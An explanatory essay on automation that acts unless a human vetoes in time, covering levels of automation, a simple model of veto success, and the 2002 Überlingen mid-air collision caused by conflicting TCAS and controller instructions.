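# Time-critical decisions and automation that acts unless a human vetoes in time

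## What a veto window is and how much time a person needs

A veto window is the time between a machine announcing or beginning an action and the last moment a person can stop it. If nobody does, the machine goes ahead. Designers build these windows into machines that have to act within seconds or minutes, such as aircraft autopilots, air-defence missiles, fire-suppression systems and, more recently, AI programs that write and run code. The veto's usefulness depends mostly on how long the window stays open and what the person can find out before it closes.

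One example is an optional safeguard on the Cirrus SR22, a single-engine light aircraft. Thin air at altitude starves the brain of oxygen (hypoxia), and a pilot can drift into unconsciousness without noticing. Cirrus Design's handbook supplement *Hypoxia Detection and Automatic Descent* (2014) describes how the safeguard responds. Above 14,900 feet, with the autopilot on, the avionics register every key press and turn of a knob. If there are none for long enough, the display shows the message "Are you alert?" After a minute without a response, the system gives a caution and a double chime, and after another minute, a warning and a continuous tone. If the pilot still hasn't responded a minute later, which Cirrus treats as evidence that the pilot has passed out, the autopilot starts a descent to 14,000 feet. The pilot can then interrupt the descent only by disconnecting the autopilot.

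Descending unless the pilot vetoes it is a sensible default, since an unconscious pilot cannot approve a descent. The aviation news outlet The Air Current recounts that in 1999 the crew of a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart stopped answering the radio after the cabin lost pressure. The jet crashed in South Dakota nearly four hours later, killing all six people on board.

The accident inspired Emergency Autoland, a system from the avionics maker Garmin that picks an airport and lands the aircraft by itself. According to the *Emergency Autoland Overview* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the system can start after an automatic descent if the pilot then fails to respond to a check. Even someone who presses the Autoland button gets a short countdown. A pilot writing for Twin & Turbine (2023) tried it in a King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, and saw a message giving 15 seconds until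 activation.

The first activation outside testing came on 20 December 2025, also in a King Air, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025). The cabin had lost pressure in the climb out of Aspen, Colorado. Both pilots were awake and had put on their oxygen masks, and when Autoland engaged, they decided to leave it on. The aircraft announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed near Denver. The Air Current reports that Garmin had certified the system on the assumption that the crew could not fly, and that regulators therefore accepted lower reliability than they demand of airliners' automatic landing systems.

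Silence in that cockpit meant "carry on". A pilot might also be silent because they have fainted, missed the message, or are still working out what to do, and the autopilot does the same thing in every case.

### Ten levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for these arrangements comes from work on undersea robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and ranked the ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the ranking in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and engineers now usually cite that version. The table paraphrases that version and adds the default action, which is what happens if the person does nothing.

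| Level | What the computer does | Default action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead when time runs out |
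| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The action has already gone ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The same |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | The same |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The same |

At level 6, the restricted-time veto, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. A level 5 machine can have the same sensors, recommendation and operator, but its designer has made it act only if the operator approves. An operator who is distracted, confused or slow therefore blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

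At level 7 there is no veto window before the action. The person hears about it afterwards and can only undo it, if that is possible. The boundary with level 6 is less clear when an action takes time, because a person may be able to stop it partway. A pilot can cut short the Cirrus descent at any point, so the veto window stays open after the machine has begun to act. With a missile that nobody can recall or destroy in flight, any veto has to come before launch.

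In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Miller (2005) explained the difference between levels 5 and 6 in terms of a supervisor and a subordinate. Under "approval", the subordinate submits a plan and waits for the supervisor to approve it. Under "override", the subordinate may proceed, perhaps after an agreed delay, until the supervisor steps in. Miller also warned, in a point that applies to every timed veto, that there is no guarantee the supervisor can intervene in time or that intervening will leave the system stable.

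Parasuraman and colleagues also split the machine's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and they let each stage have its own level of automation. A person may therefore hold a veto over the machine's choice while the machine does all the gathering and analysing. Any evidence against the choice then has to come from the machine's own information and analysis.

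### Consent, exception and the loop

Engineers call the level 5 arrangement management by consent. The machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. In management by exception, the machine acts by default, and a person steps in only to stop or change the action. The restricted-time veto is management by exception with a deadline for stepping in.

*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces management by exception to factory management in the decades around 1900. Frederick Taylor, the best-known advocate of "scientific" management, wanted an assistant to go through the reports and mark whatever departed from the normal, so that the manager could ignore the rest. In the 1970s control engineers used computers to do this filtering.

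Military and aviation writers more often speak of the loop. With a person in the loop, the action waits for that person. With a person on the loop, the machine acts while the person watches and can intervene. A person out of the loop has no way to intervene. Usage varies (The Air Current, for instance, takes "in" to mean responsible for intervening and "on" to mean capable of it), and Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, objected to treating the matter as a yes-or-no choice. The labels also describe a formal arrangement, so someone can be classed as on the loop even if the window closes before they could have read the message, which in practice leaves them out of it.

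In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred automation that acts only with their consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception, in which automation acts unless a human vetoes it, when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point. A survey of preferences cannot show which arrangement works better, but short time and heavy workload also push designers towards management by exception.

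Time available is how long the situation allows for a response, and time required is how long a person needs to notice, judge and act. If a situation allows 10 seconds and the person needs 20, a system that waits for the person's consent will never act in time. That may be harmless, but where inaction means flying into a mountain, the designer makes action the default and lets the person veto it. However, a person too slow to approve an action in 10 seconds is also too slow to veto it, and a hurried veto can interrupt a manoeuvre halfway through. If even less time is available, the designer has little reason to keep the veto, and the system becomes fully automatic.

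Heavy workload has the same effect even when no single decision is urgent. One person can judge only so many proposals an hour. If each action needs the person's consent, the rest pile up and work stops. Under management by exception, where actions proceed unless someone vetoes them, the rest go ahead unexamined. Dekker and Woods describe how air traffic planners in the 1990s embraced management by exception for this reason. The planners expected more traffic than controllers could handle one aircraft at a time, so they proposed to let aircraft choose their own routes and have controllers step in when something went wrong. As the volume grows, the share of actions that anyone examines shrinks towards zero, and the arrangement then differs very little from full automation.

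### Noticing, judging and acting

The FAA advisory circular *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) breaks down how much time a pilot needs to see and react to another aircraft on a collision course. The figures come from US naval aviation safety data.

| Step | Seconds | Part of the response |
|---|---|---|
| See the object | 0.1 | Noticing |
| Recognise an aircraft | 1.0 | Noticing |
| Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 | Judging |
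| Decide which way to turn | 4.0 | Judging |
| Move the controls | 0.4 | Acting |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 | Acting |
| Total | 12.5 | |

Judging takes 9 of the 12.5 seconds, so a louder alarm or a bigger button would save very little time. The count starts when the other aircraft is already in view, and a pilot who has been reading the instruments needs another second or two to refocus. The last two seconds are the time the aircraft takes to respond. A veto must likewise come early enough for the machine to stop before it does harm.

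These are typical values, so they can understate the time needed. Sheridan notes that some people take much longer than average to grasp a situation and act correctly, especially under stress, and that recovering control from automation can take far longer than its designers expect. Nuclear operating standards address this by requiring a comparison of the time required with the time available before an operator's action is credited.

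People can also fail to reach a judgment because they lack the information they need. Dekker and Woods gathered four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a mock radar display of the proposed future airspace. One aircraft had lost its radio and its altitude reporting, and a rush of traffic was heading towards it. Someone suggested taking every incoming aircraft under direct control, which the others thought would be a scramble. Controlling only the leading aircraft might push them into the ones behind. A general warning would have been easy to send, but nobody could say what the silent aircraft would do. The controllers agreed on none of these options, and one suggested that the incoming pilots had a better view of the problem on their own collision displays.

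Dekker and Woods call this a double bind because a supervisor who steps in early cannot justify it, while one who waits for evidence has no time left to use it. Six people with a static display are not enough to estimate a failure rate, but they failed at the decision even without a hard time limit.

### A simple model of the veto

Two things have to go right for a veto to stop a wrong action. The person must finish in time, and must then reach the right answer:

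chance that a veto stops a wrong action = chance of finishing within the window × chance of judging rightly once finished

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the two factors behave. Suppose the total response time, from the opening of the window to the completed veto, follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6. This means that the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution suits response times because it never falls below zero and has a long tail of slow responses. The chance of finishing within *t* seconds is then Φ(ln(*t*/20)/0.6), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 30-second window, ln(1.5) is about 0.405, dividing by 0.6 gives 0.68, and Φ(0.68) is about 0.75. Suppose also that a person who finishes judging a wrong action has a 60% chance of spotting the error.

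| Window | Responses that finish in time | Wrong actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12% | 7% |
| 30 seconds | 75% | 45% |
| 60 seconds | 97% | 58% |

Lengthening the window from 10 seconds to 30 stops six times as many errors, but going from 30 to 60 adds only 13 percentage points, and no window stops more than 60% of errors. A designer whose window is shorter than the typical response time should therefore try to lengthen it. Once the window is comfortably longer than that, extra seconds help little, and further gains have to come from improving the person's judgement, through a clearer display or a source of information that the machine lacks. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, makes that judgement worse.

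People also veto good actions, and when wrong actions are rare, even a careful person will block more good actions than wrong ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong and the window is 30 seconds. The person stops about 4.5 of the wrong ones. They also finish judging about 743 of the 990 good ones, and if they wrongly reject 2% of those, they block about 15 good actions. The vetoes are worthwhile if letting one wrong action through does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as blocking one good action.

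The same figures show the effect of moving from level 5 to level 6. Under a consent arrangement with the same 30-second deadline, an action goes ahead only if the person finishes judging it and approves. About 3 of the 10 wrong actions would then get through, compared with 5.5 under the veto, but about 262 good actions would fail to happen in time, compared with 15. The person is as fast and as accurate in both arrangements. The difference comes entirely from the judgements they don't finish, which let actions through under the veto but block them under consent.

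If two actions come up together, each with a 30-second window, and the person handles them one after the other, the chance of finishing the second in time falls from 75% to about 20%.

The model's assumptions favor short windows in at least two ways. It assumes accuracy is fixed, though a person rushing to beat a 10-second limit will probably judge worse than one with a minute to spare. It also uses one distribution of response times for everyone, though a person who has watched a quiet screen for hours may take far longer to notice that the window has opened. The 7% in the top row is therefore better read as an upper limit for this imaginary operator than as an estimate.

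Allowing more time for a veto usually lets the danger the machine is there to deal with get worse. Gas fire-extinguishing systems are a familiar example. They flood a room with gas after a warning, which is mainly meant to let people get out and leaves little time to search the room for a false alarm. Under the British standard set out in *Fixed Gaseous Fire Extinguishing Systems* (2020), a guide from the FIA, the fire-protection trade association, the warning should be as short as possible and no longer than 30 seconds unless the parties agree on more.

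The systems the FIA discusses can therefore include a hold-off button near the exit. One person keeps it pressed while a colleague searches, and letting go starts the countdown again. The FIA points out that this countdown causes an unwanted delay once the searcher has found a real fire and everybody wants the gas immediately. The button is still a clever design because pressing it requires noticing but hardly any judgment, and the gas is not released by default while someone holds the button down. This approach depends on a hazard that can wait a minute, so it would not work for two aircraft closing on each other.

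### The dispute over the levels

Some researchers doubt that the ten levels of automation are worth keeping. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that decades of research have failed to produce useful predictions about whether raising the level will improve or worsen operators' performance and their understanding of what is going on. An earlier review of 18 experiments had found consistent patterns, but only four of the 18 used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four and added one of their own, with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator.

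The patterns did not hold across the five studies. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance in routine work was zero in three, strongly negative in one and perfectly positive in one. Five studies are limited evidence for rejecting a theory. A zero may mean only that a study found no statistically significant difference, and Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about the ranking method, which they took from the review. But the burden of proof is on those who want to use the levels to predict performance in a cockpit or a control room, and on this evidence they have not met it.

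Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA working group which found that several airlines had based policies on a fixed ladder of automation levels and then dropped it, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that fit no single ladder. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and no one said yes.

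David Kaber, to whom Jamieson and Skraaning were replying, defended the levels as handy and as the best thing that human-factors research had to offer designers. That is a weak defence if the predictions are wrong. The scale is easier to defend as a description of authority, meaning what the machine may do without asking. Miller had already read it this way, and on his reading it describes little about the tasks themselves or how well anyone performs them. The airlines' experience is then a reason to assign a level to each function separately, and the failed predictions don't affect the distinction between levels 5 and 6. Anyone can check which side of that line a function falls on by leaving the controls alone and seeing whether the machine acts.

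## Collision advisories in the cockpit and the Überlingen collision of 2002

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) works out an escape manoeuvre and announces it in a synthetic voice, but the pilot has to fly it. In 2002, an airliner stayed on course towards the other aircraft if its pilot did nothing. This puts TCAS II at level 4 of the ten levels of automation, but pilots still have as little time to respond as many timed vetoes allow. On the night of 1 July 2002, near Überlingen on Lake Constance, a crew had about half a minute to choose between a TCAS advisory and an air traffic controller's opposite order. They followed the controller, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

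### How TCAS II works

The German air accident bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) gives the fullest account of the collision and of TCAS as it worked at the time. Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers queries from ground radar and TCAS with the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS works out the other aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes, finds its direction with a directional antenna, and reads its altitude from the reply. It can detect aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above or below, but only if they have a working transponder.

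Every second, the computer estimates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest together:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when this time falls below 48 seconds and a resolution advisory when it falls below 35. The aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 718 knots. They were 9.94 nautical miles (about 50 seconds) apart at the traffic advisory and 7.11 nautical miles (about 36 seconds) apart at the resolution advisory. According to FAA slides, the working formula also adjusts the distance, so an alert can come slightly earlier than simple division suggests.

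A traffic advisory is a spoken "traffic, traffic" and a yellow circle on the display. The crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but should not manoeuvre yet. The FAA's accident account, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, gives two reasons: the display is too imprecise to steer by, and the other crew would not know about the manoeuvre.

The resolution advisory is the command to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend". The logic searches for a direction that will give a vertical gap of at least 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude, and gives priority to one that does not take the aircraft through each other's height. At Überlingen the two aircraft were about 50 feet apart vertically, and the lower one received the "descend" advisory.

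The pilot then has to disconnect the autopilot and start the manoeuvre within five seconds, with a gentle push or pull of about a quarter of a g, until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. If that is not enough, TCAS calls for 2,500 feet a minute, and the pilot is expected to respond within 2.5 seconds. Pilots usually spend most of their reaction time to another aircraft judging the situation. TCAS has already done this when it issues the advisory, which is why the designers could expect a response within five seconds. They allowed no time for the pilot to check the advisory against another source.

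Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the two crews moving in opposite directions. A rate of 1,500 feet a minute is 25 feet a second. With 35 seconds to go, an aircraft whose pilot waits five seconds, takes three more to build up the rate and then holds it will have moved about 710 feet by the closest approach. If both aircraft start at the same height, the gap between them is then:

| | Second aircraft climbs | Second aircraft stays level | Second aircraft descends |
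|---|---|---|---|
| First aircraft descends | 1,420 feet | 710 feet | 0 |
| First aircraft stays level | 710 feet | 0 | 710 feet |

If one crew ignores its advisory, the aircraft should still avoid a collision as long as the other crew complies. But if one crew manoeuvres against its advisory while the other complies, the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

### How the two aircraft came to be at the same height

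One aircraft was a Tupolev Tu-154M of Bashkirian Airlines, on a charter flight from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, most of them children. The other was a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots on board. Both were over southern Germany, in airspace that Germany had delegated to the Swiss control centre in Zurich.

Zurich had two controllers on the night shift. One went to rest in a lounge at about 21:15 (all times are UTC, two hours behind local time), under an unofficial arrangement that management had known about and tolerated for years. The other covered all of Zurich's airspace, doing the jobs of both planning and radar controller and some of the supervisor's duties.

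That same evening, technicians were reorganising the upper airspace sectors in the centre's computers. To do this, they put the radar into a fallback mode and switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller did not realise that in fallback mode his screen no longer displayed the short-term conflict alert, which warns of aircraft about to come too close. The BFU estimated that the alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A system manager and another controller were in the room to support the work, but nobody had told the controller that he could call on them.

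At 21:30:11 the Tupolev's crew reported to Zurich that they were at 36,000 feet. The Boeing had levelled off at the same height 21 seconds earlier, about 64 miles away on a crossing path. The controller did not notice. He was busy with a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen, which he had to handle from a second workstation on a different frequency, and he was trying to telephone the airport about it. The backup telephone system had a fault, and all seven of his attempts failed.

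Controllers in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, saw the danger. Their conflict alert went off at 21:33:24, and from 21:33:36 they tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the regulations required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU defended their decision not to broadcast, arguing that a warning would have caused confusion and would very probably not have prevented the collision.

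To keep the aircraft properly separated, the controller needed to send the Tupolev down by 21:33:49, but he did so exactly a minute late.

### The last 50 seconds

The times below come from the BFU's final report, which combined data from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The captain was flying from the left seat, supervised by an instructor in the right seat who was in command. The navigator, the flight engineer and a copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them.

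| Time | Seconds left | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic". |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. The message takes almost eight seconds, and the instructor orders the descent before it ends. |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS issues "climb, climb" in the Tupolev, whose pilot is already pushing the nose down, and "descend, descend" in the Boeing, whose captain disconnects the autopilot within about two seconds. |
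| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS is calling for a climb. The instructor replies that the controller "is guiding us down". The copilot asks, "Descend?" |
| 21:35:02 | 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back on the control column, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the order. Two seconds later the pilot pushes forward again. |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing, and the captain complies. |
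| 21:35:13 | 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right. It is at their ten o'clock. |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent". The controller is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear them. |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev. The copilot repeats it aloud, and the descent continues. |
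| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

An early report in Flight International placed the mistaken "two o'clock" call 30 seconds before the collision. The times in the final report place it 19 seconds before, when the crew had already acknowledged the second order. The mistake led the instructor to search the wrong part of the sky, but it cannot explain why he chose to descend.

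The controller's order came in the 14 seconds between the traffic advisory and the resolution advisory, when the Tupolev's crew knew about the conflict and were waiting to be told how to avoid it. The BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. In simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, the original advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately, so the collision would probably not have happened if the controller had never noticed the conflict.

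The BFU also concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not directed the Boeing to descend too. The TCAS advisories would also have worked if both crews had followed them, but the Boeing crew followed TCAS and the other crew followed the controller.

Even the last advisory may have left enough time. If the Tupolev's pilot had responded to "increase climb" after 2.5 seconds with a pull of 0.35 g, the strongest that TCAS procedures call for, the aircraft would have been about 170 feet above its actual path, several times the height of a Boeing 757. This rough estimate assumes that a pilot who had spent half a minute descending would have reacted exactly as the procedures prescribe.

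### What each of them could know

The controller could not see the TCAS advisories because the equipment did not send them to the ground. His radar display updated only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing at 35,900 feet, within normal tolerance. The Boeing's descent became visible at 21:35:24, but by then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

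International procedures forbade controllers to interfere with an aircraft once its pilot had reported a resolution advisory, so the safeguard depended on a radio call. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the advisory came, because the copilot had gone to the lavatory, and for some seconds afterwards the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. The Boeing's crew reported the advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, just as the Airbus called on the other frequency.

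The Boeing's captain was listening to the same frequency, so he may have had a clue that the Tupolev was descending. However, his own advisory sounded during the last second of the controller's first order, and the BFU thought it unlikely that he had taken in what the order meant for him. The copilot was hurrying back to his seat and was not yet wearing a headset.

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute and could see its lights, but in the dark this helped very little. The aircraft were closing at about 365 metres a second, and the Boeing looked too small for anyone to judge its height or path until it was too late. The BFU calculated that, from the Tupolev's cockpit, it would have appeared 2.3 milliradians across at the resolution advisory, about the width of a pencil three metres away. Eight seconds before the collision, it would still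 have looked only as wide as a pencil held at arm's length.

The crew seem to have overlooked that their advisory was one of a pair. An advisory to climb meant that the other crew had very probably received one to descend. The controller had spoken to only one aircraft, so his order did not imply a matching instruction to the other. The BFU suggested that the instructor may have made his choice because he had great confidence in controllers, had reservations about TCAS, or was too unfamiliar with it to know that advisories come in pairs. It could not determine which of these reasons applied.

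His training had given him little reason to think otherwise. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and the airline had no simulator that included it. The pilots had taken a course and practised in a parked aircraft, but according to the airline none of them had experienced a real TCAS event. Only the copilot, who had no official function on the flight, questioned the descent. He did so twice, and the instructor overruled or ignored him.

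### Rules that pointed both ways

The Tupolev's flight manual described obeying controllers and keeping a good lookout as the most important protection against collisions, with TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's TCAS guide was similarly ambiguous. It required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance, but also described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could easily take to mean that the controller came first.

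The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for international flying, had done no better. It had warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but in an attachment to an annex of mainly technical specifications. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. None of its documents dealt plainly with cases where a controller told pilots to do the opposite of a simultaneous advisory.

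A Russian national rule also required a pilot who met another aircraft at the same height to descend if it was on the left, as the Boeing was. German rules applied in that airspace, and the BFU considered right-of-way rules irrelevant to a night encounter at such speed. Still, a crew trained in Russia may have found it natural to descend.

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft properly separated, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against their TCAS advisory. The BFU also found underlying causes in the rules on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory, and in the Zurich management's failure to keep the workstations staffed at night.

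The accident researcher Chris Johnson argued in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for EUROCONTROL, that the BFU's report contained too little about the risk assessment that should come before major maintenance, and that the Swiss had missed the chance to learn from two earlier near misses. The criticism is fair. The loss of the visual alert and the direct telephone lines was a foreseeable result of planned work, and the BFU itself noted that the company's risk manager had not known about the work.

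Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In February 2004, before the investigation report was published, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others.

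### The Japanese warning and the rule of 2003

Two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, nearly collided over Japan on 31 January 2001, seventeen months before Überlingen. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number by mistake. TCAS then issued a climb advisory to the 747 and a descent advisory to the DC-10. The 747's crew kept following the controller's instruction while the DC-10's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended. It was daylight, and the 747's captain saw the DC-10 in time to dive beneath it. The aircraft missed each other by an estimated 135 metres, and the dive injured about 100 people.

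The Japanese controller had made a slip, whereas the order at Überlingen was workable but late. The difference mattered little, because a controller who cannot see the advisories and picks a direction for one aircraft will contradict TCAS roughly half the time, however competent the choice.

Japan's investigators published their report eleven days after Überlingen and asked ICAO to make clear that advisories take precedence over controllers' instructions. The BFU made a similar recommendation that October. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

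After ICAO's change, TCAS was still at level 4, but its recommendations had become close to orders, and pilots could refuse them only for safety reasons.

The old wording has persisted. A later FAA circular, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, still describes TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control's separation service, although it also stresses the need for an immediate and correct response. In May 2004, after ICAO's change, the BFU still asked it to make the rules uniform and check that airlines followed them. The BFU also wanted TCAS to send its advisories automatically to controllers' screens, which would have addressed the Überlingen controller's ignorance of them more directly than any rule for pilots.

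### Should pilots simply obey?

The obvious lesson of Überlingen is that pilots should follow TCAS commands, but doing so protects a crew only if the other crew also follows its commands or at least does nothing. The Boeing's crew followed theirs, and the BFU found no fault with them. They started down within the five seconds and steepened the descent when TCAS commanded it. According to the BFU, this second response reduced the height difference between the two aircraft.

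Both aircraft carried TCAS version 7, which could issue a reversal if a crew flew opposite to its advisory. A reversal swaps the climb and descend instructions between the two aircraft. To prevent advisories from flipping back and forth, the designers allowed reversals only under certain conditions. One was that the aircraft to be switched to a climb already had to be more than 100 feet above the other. At Überlingen both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate and stayed within about 100 feet of each other vertically, so the logic never triggered a reversal.

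Engineers had developed a modification for such cases before the accident. When EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with this modification, TCAS reversed the advisories, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed their new advisory. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014), a briefing for pilots, lists flaws in the reversal logic among the reasons for that version. An FAA booklet says the improvement is meant for "vertical chase situations", like the one at Überlingen.

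Requiring pilots to obey TCAS over the controller also depends on TCAS having better information. In the last minute before a collision, it usually does. At Überlingen, TCAS recalculated every second, while the controller's radar picture was up to 12 seconds old and he needed another eight seconds to speak his instruction. But TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder has failed, and each airliner carries only one TCAS unit. Earlier in a conflict, the controller has the advantage because he can see the flight plans and surrounding traffic, and can resolve the conflict before TCAS issues any advisory.

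There is therefore a serious case for letting pilots use their discretion. The software had a flaw that engineers already knew about, and a pilot who must always obey cannot compensate for such flaws. If the Boeing's captain had understood the order to the Tupolev and stayed level, both aircraft would have survived. In Japan, a pilot prevented a collision by sight. The FAA's 2001 circular on TCAS, in force before Überlingen, also let pilots disregard an advisory if they definitely had the other aircraft in sight and were sure they could stay clear of it.

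A pilot who knows where the other aircraft is still does not know what its crew will do over the next 20 seconds. TCAS coordinates the two crews by sending them in opposite directions, and this fails if each crew reconsiders its instruction separately. The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final say, but it thought that a pilot in this position has no better basis for a decision than TCAS can give. The Japanese case is also weaker evidence for discretion than it seems, because the captain's dive, though a good one, would not have been necessary if the crew had climbed as advised.

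The best compromise is to let pilots decline an advisory but not reverse it. German guidance from 2000 already let pilots disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft and judged that no change of course was needed, but told them never to manoeuvre the opposite way. This makes sense because, as the table of gaps above shows, a crew that stays level while the other complies loses half of the planned 1,420 feet, while one that goes the opposite way loses all of it.

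Declining an advisory is safe only while it is rare, because two crews that both stay level will still collide. It also doesn't help a crew that has already started to descend on a controller's order when the advisory sounds. The Tupolev's crew needed to stop descending and climb within a few seconds, while the controller was still urging them to descend. Some later airliners can fly the advisory on autopilot, which removes the pilot's delay, but the outcome still depends on what the other aircraft does.

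## Letting the autopilot fly the collision advisory

Pilots have been required since 2003 to follow a resolution advisory immediately, but they often follow it late, weakly or not at all. The best evidence comes from radar recordings of the busy airspace over western and central Europe. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, examined 12 months of these recordings, covering more than nine million flight hours, and found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The recordings date from the late 2010s, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

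Michalski and Drozdowski measured compliance in two ways. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed TCAS required. The lenient method allows the pilot five seconds to react, then assumes a quarter-g pull, with a margin of 300 feet a minute for radar error. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS issues an advisory to level off. In the three seconds that remain after the reaction time, the pull would slow the descent by about 1,450 feet a minute, to about 550. With the margin added, a pilot still descending at 850 feet a minute counts as following the advisory.

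| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | No such category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |
| Advisories assessed | 1,032 | 894 |

The lenient figure for opposite responses is probably nearer the truth, because most of the strict method's "opposite" cases were pilots who levelled off as instructed, but late. Even under the lenient method, though, pilots correctly followed only 85 of 270 advisories to climb or descend (31%), the ones that matter most, and in nine cases they went the wrong way.

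Radar cannot show why pilots don't follow advisories. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, summarised in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, pilots reported not following 15% of advisories, most often because they had the other aircraft in sight. Radar data show a much higher rate, perhaps because pilots who respond late or weakly still believe that they complied.

### How the Airbus function works

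The standard procedure requires the pilot to disconnect the autopilot and fly the advisory by hand. After Überlingen, Airbus developed a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory, to avoid excessive or incorrect reactions by crews, according to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023). The function is called AP/FD TCAS, after the autopilot and the flight director, which draws guidance bars on the pilot's display to show how to steer.

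Airbus Safety First's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes the sequence. At the traffic advisory, the function arms itself and "TCAS" appears on the panel that lists the autopilot's modes. The pilot flying calls out "TCAS blue" and checks that the automatic throttle is on. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet a minute inside the green band, which marks the speeds that satisfy the advisory. The pilot monitors the vertical speed to check that it reaches this target. Once the conflict is over, the autopilot returns towards the altitude the crew had selected, at 1,000 feet a minute.

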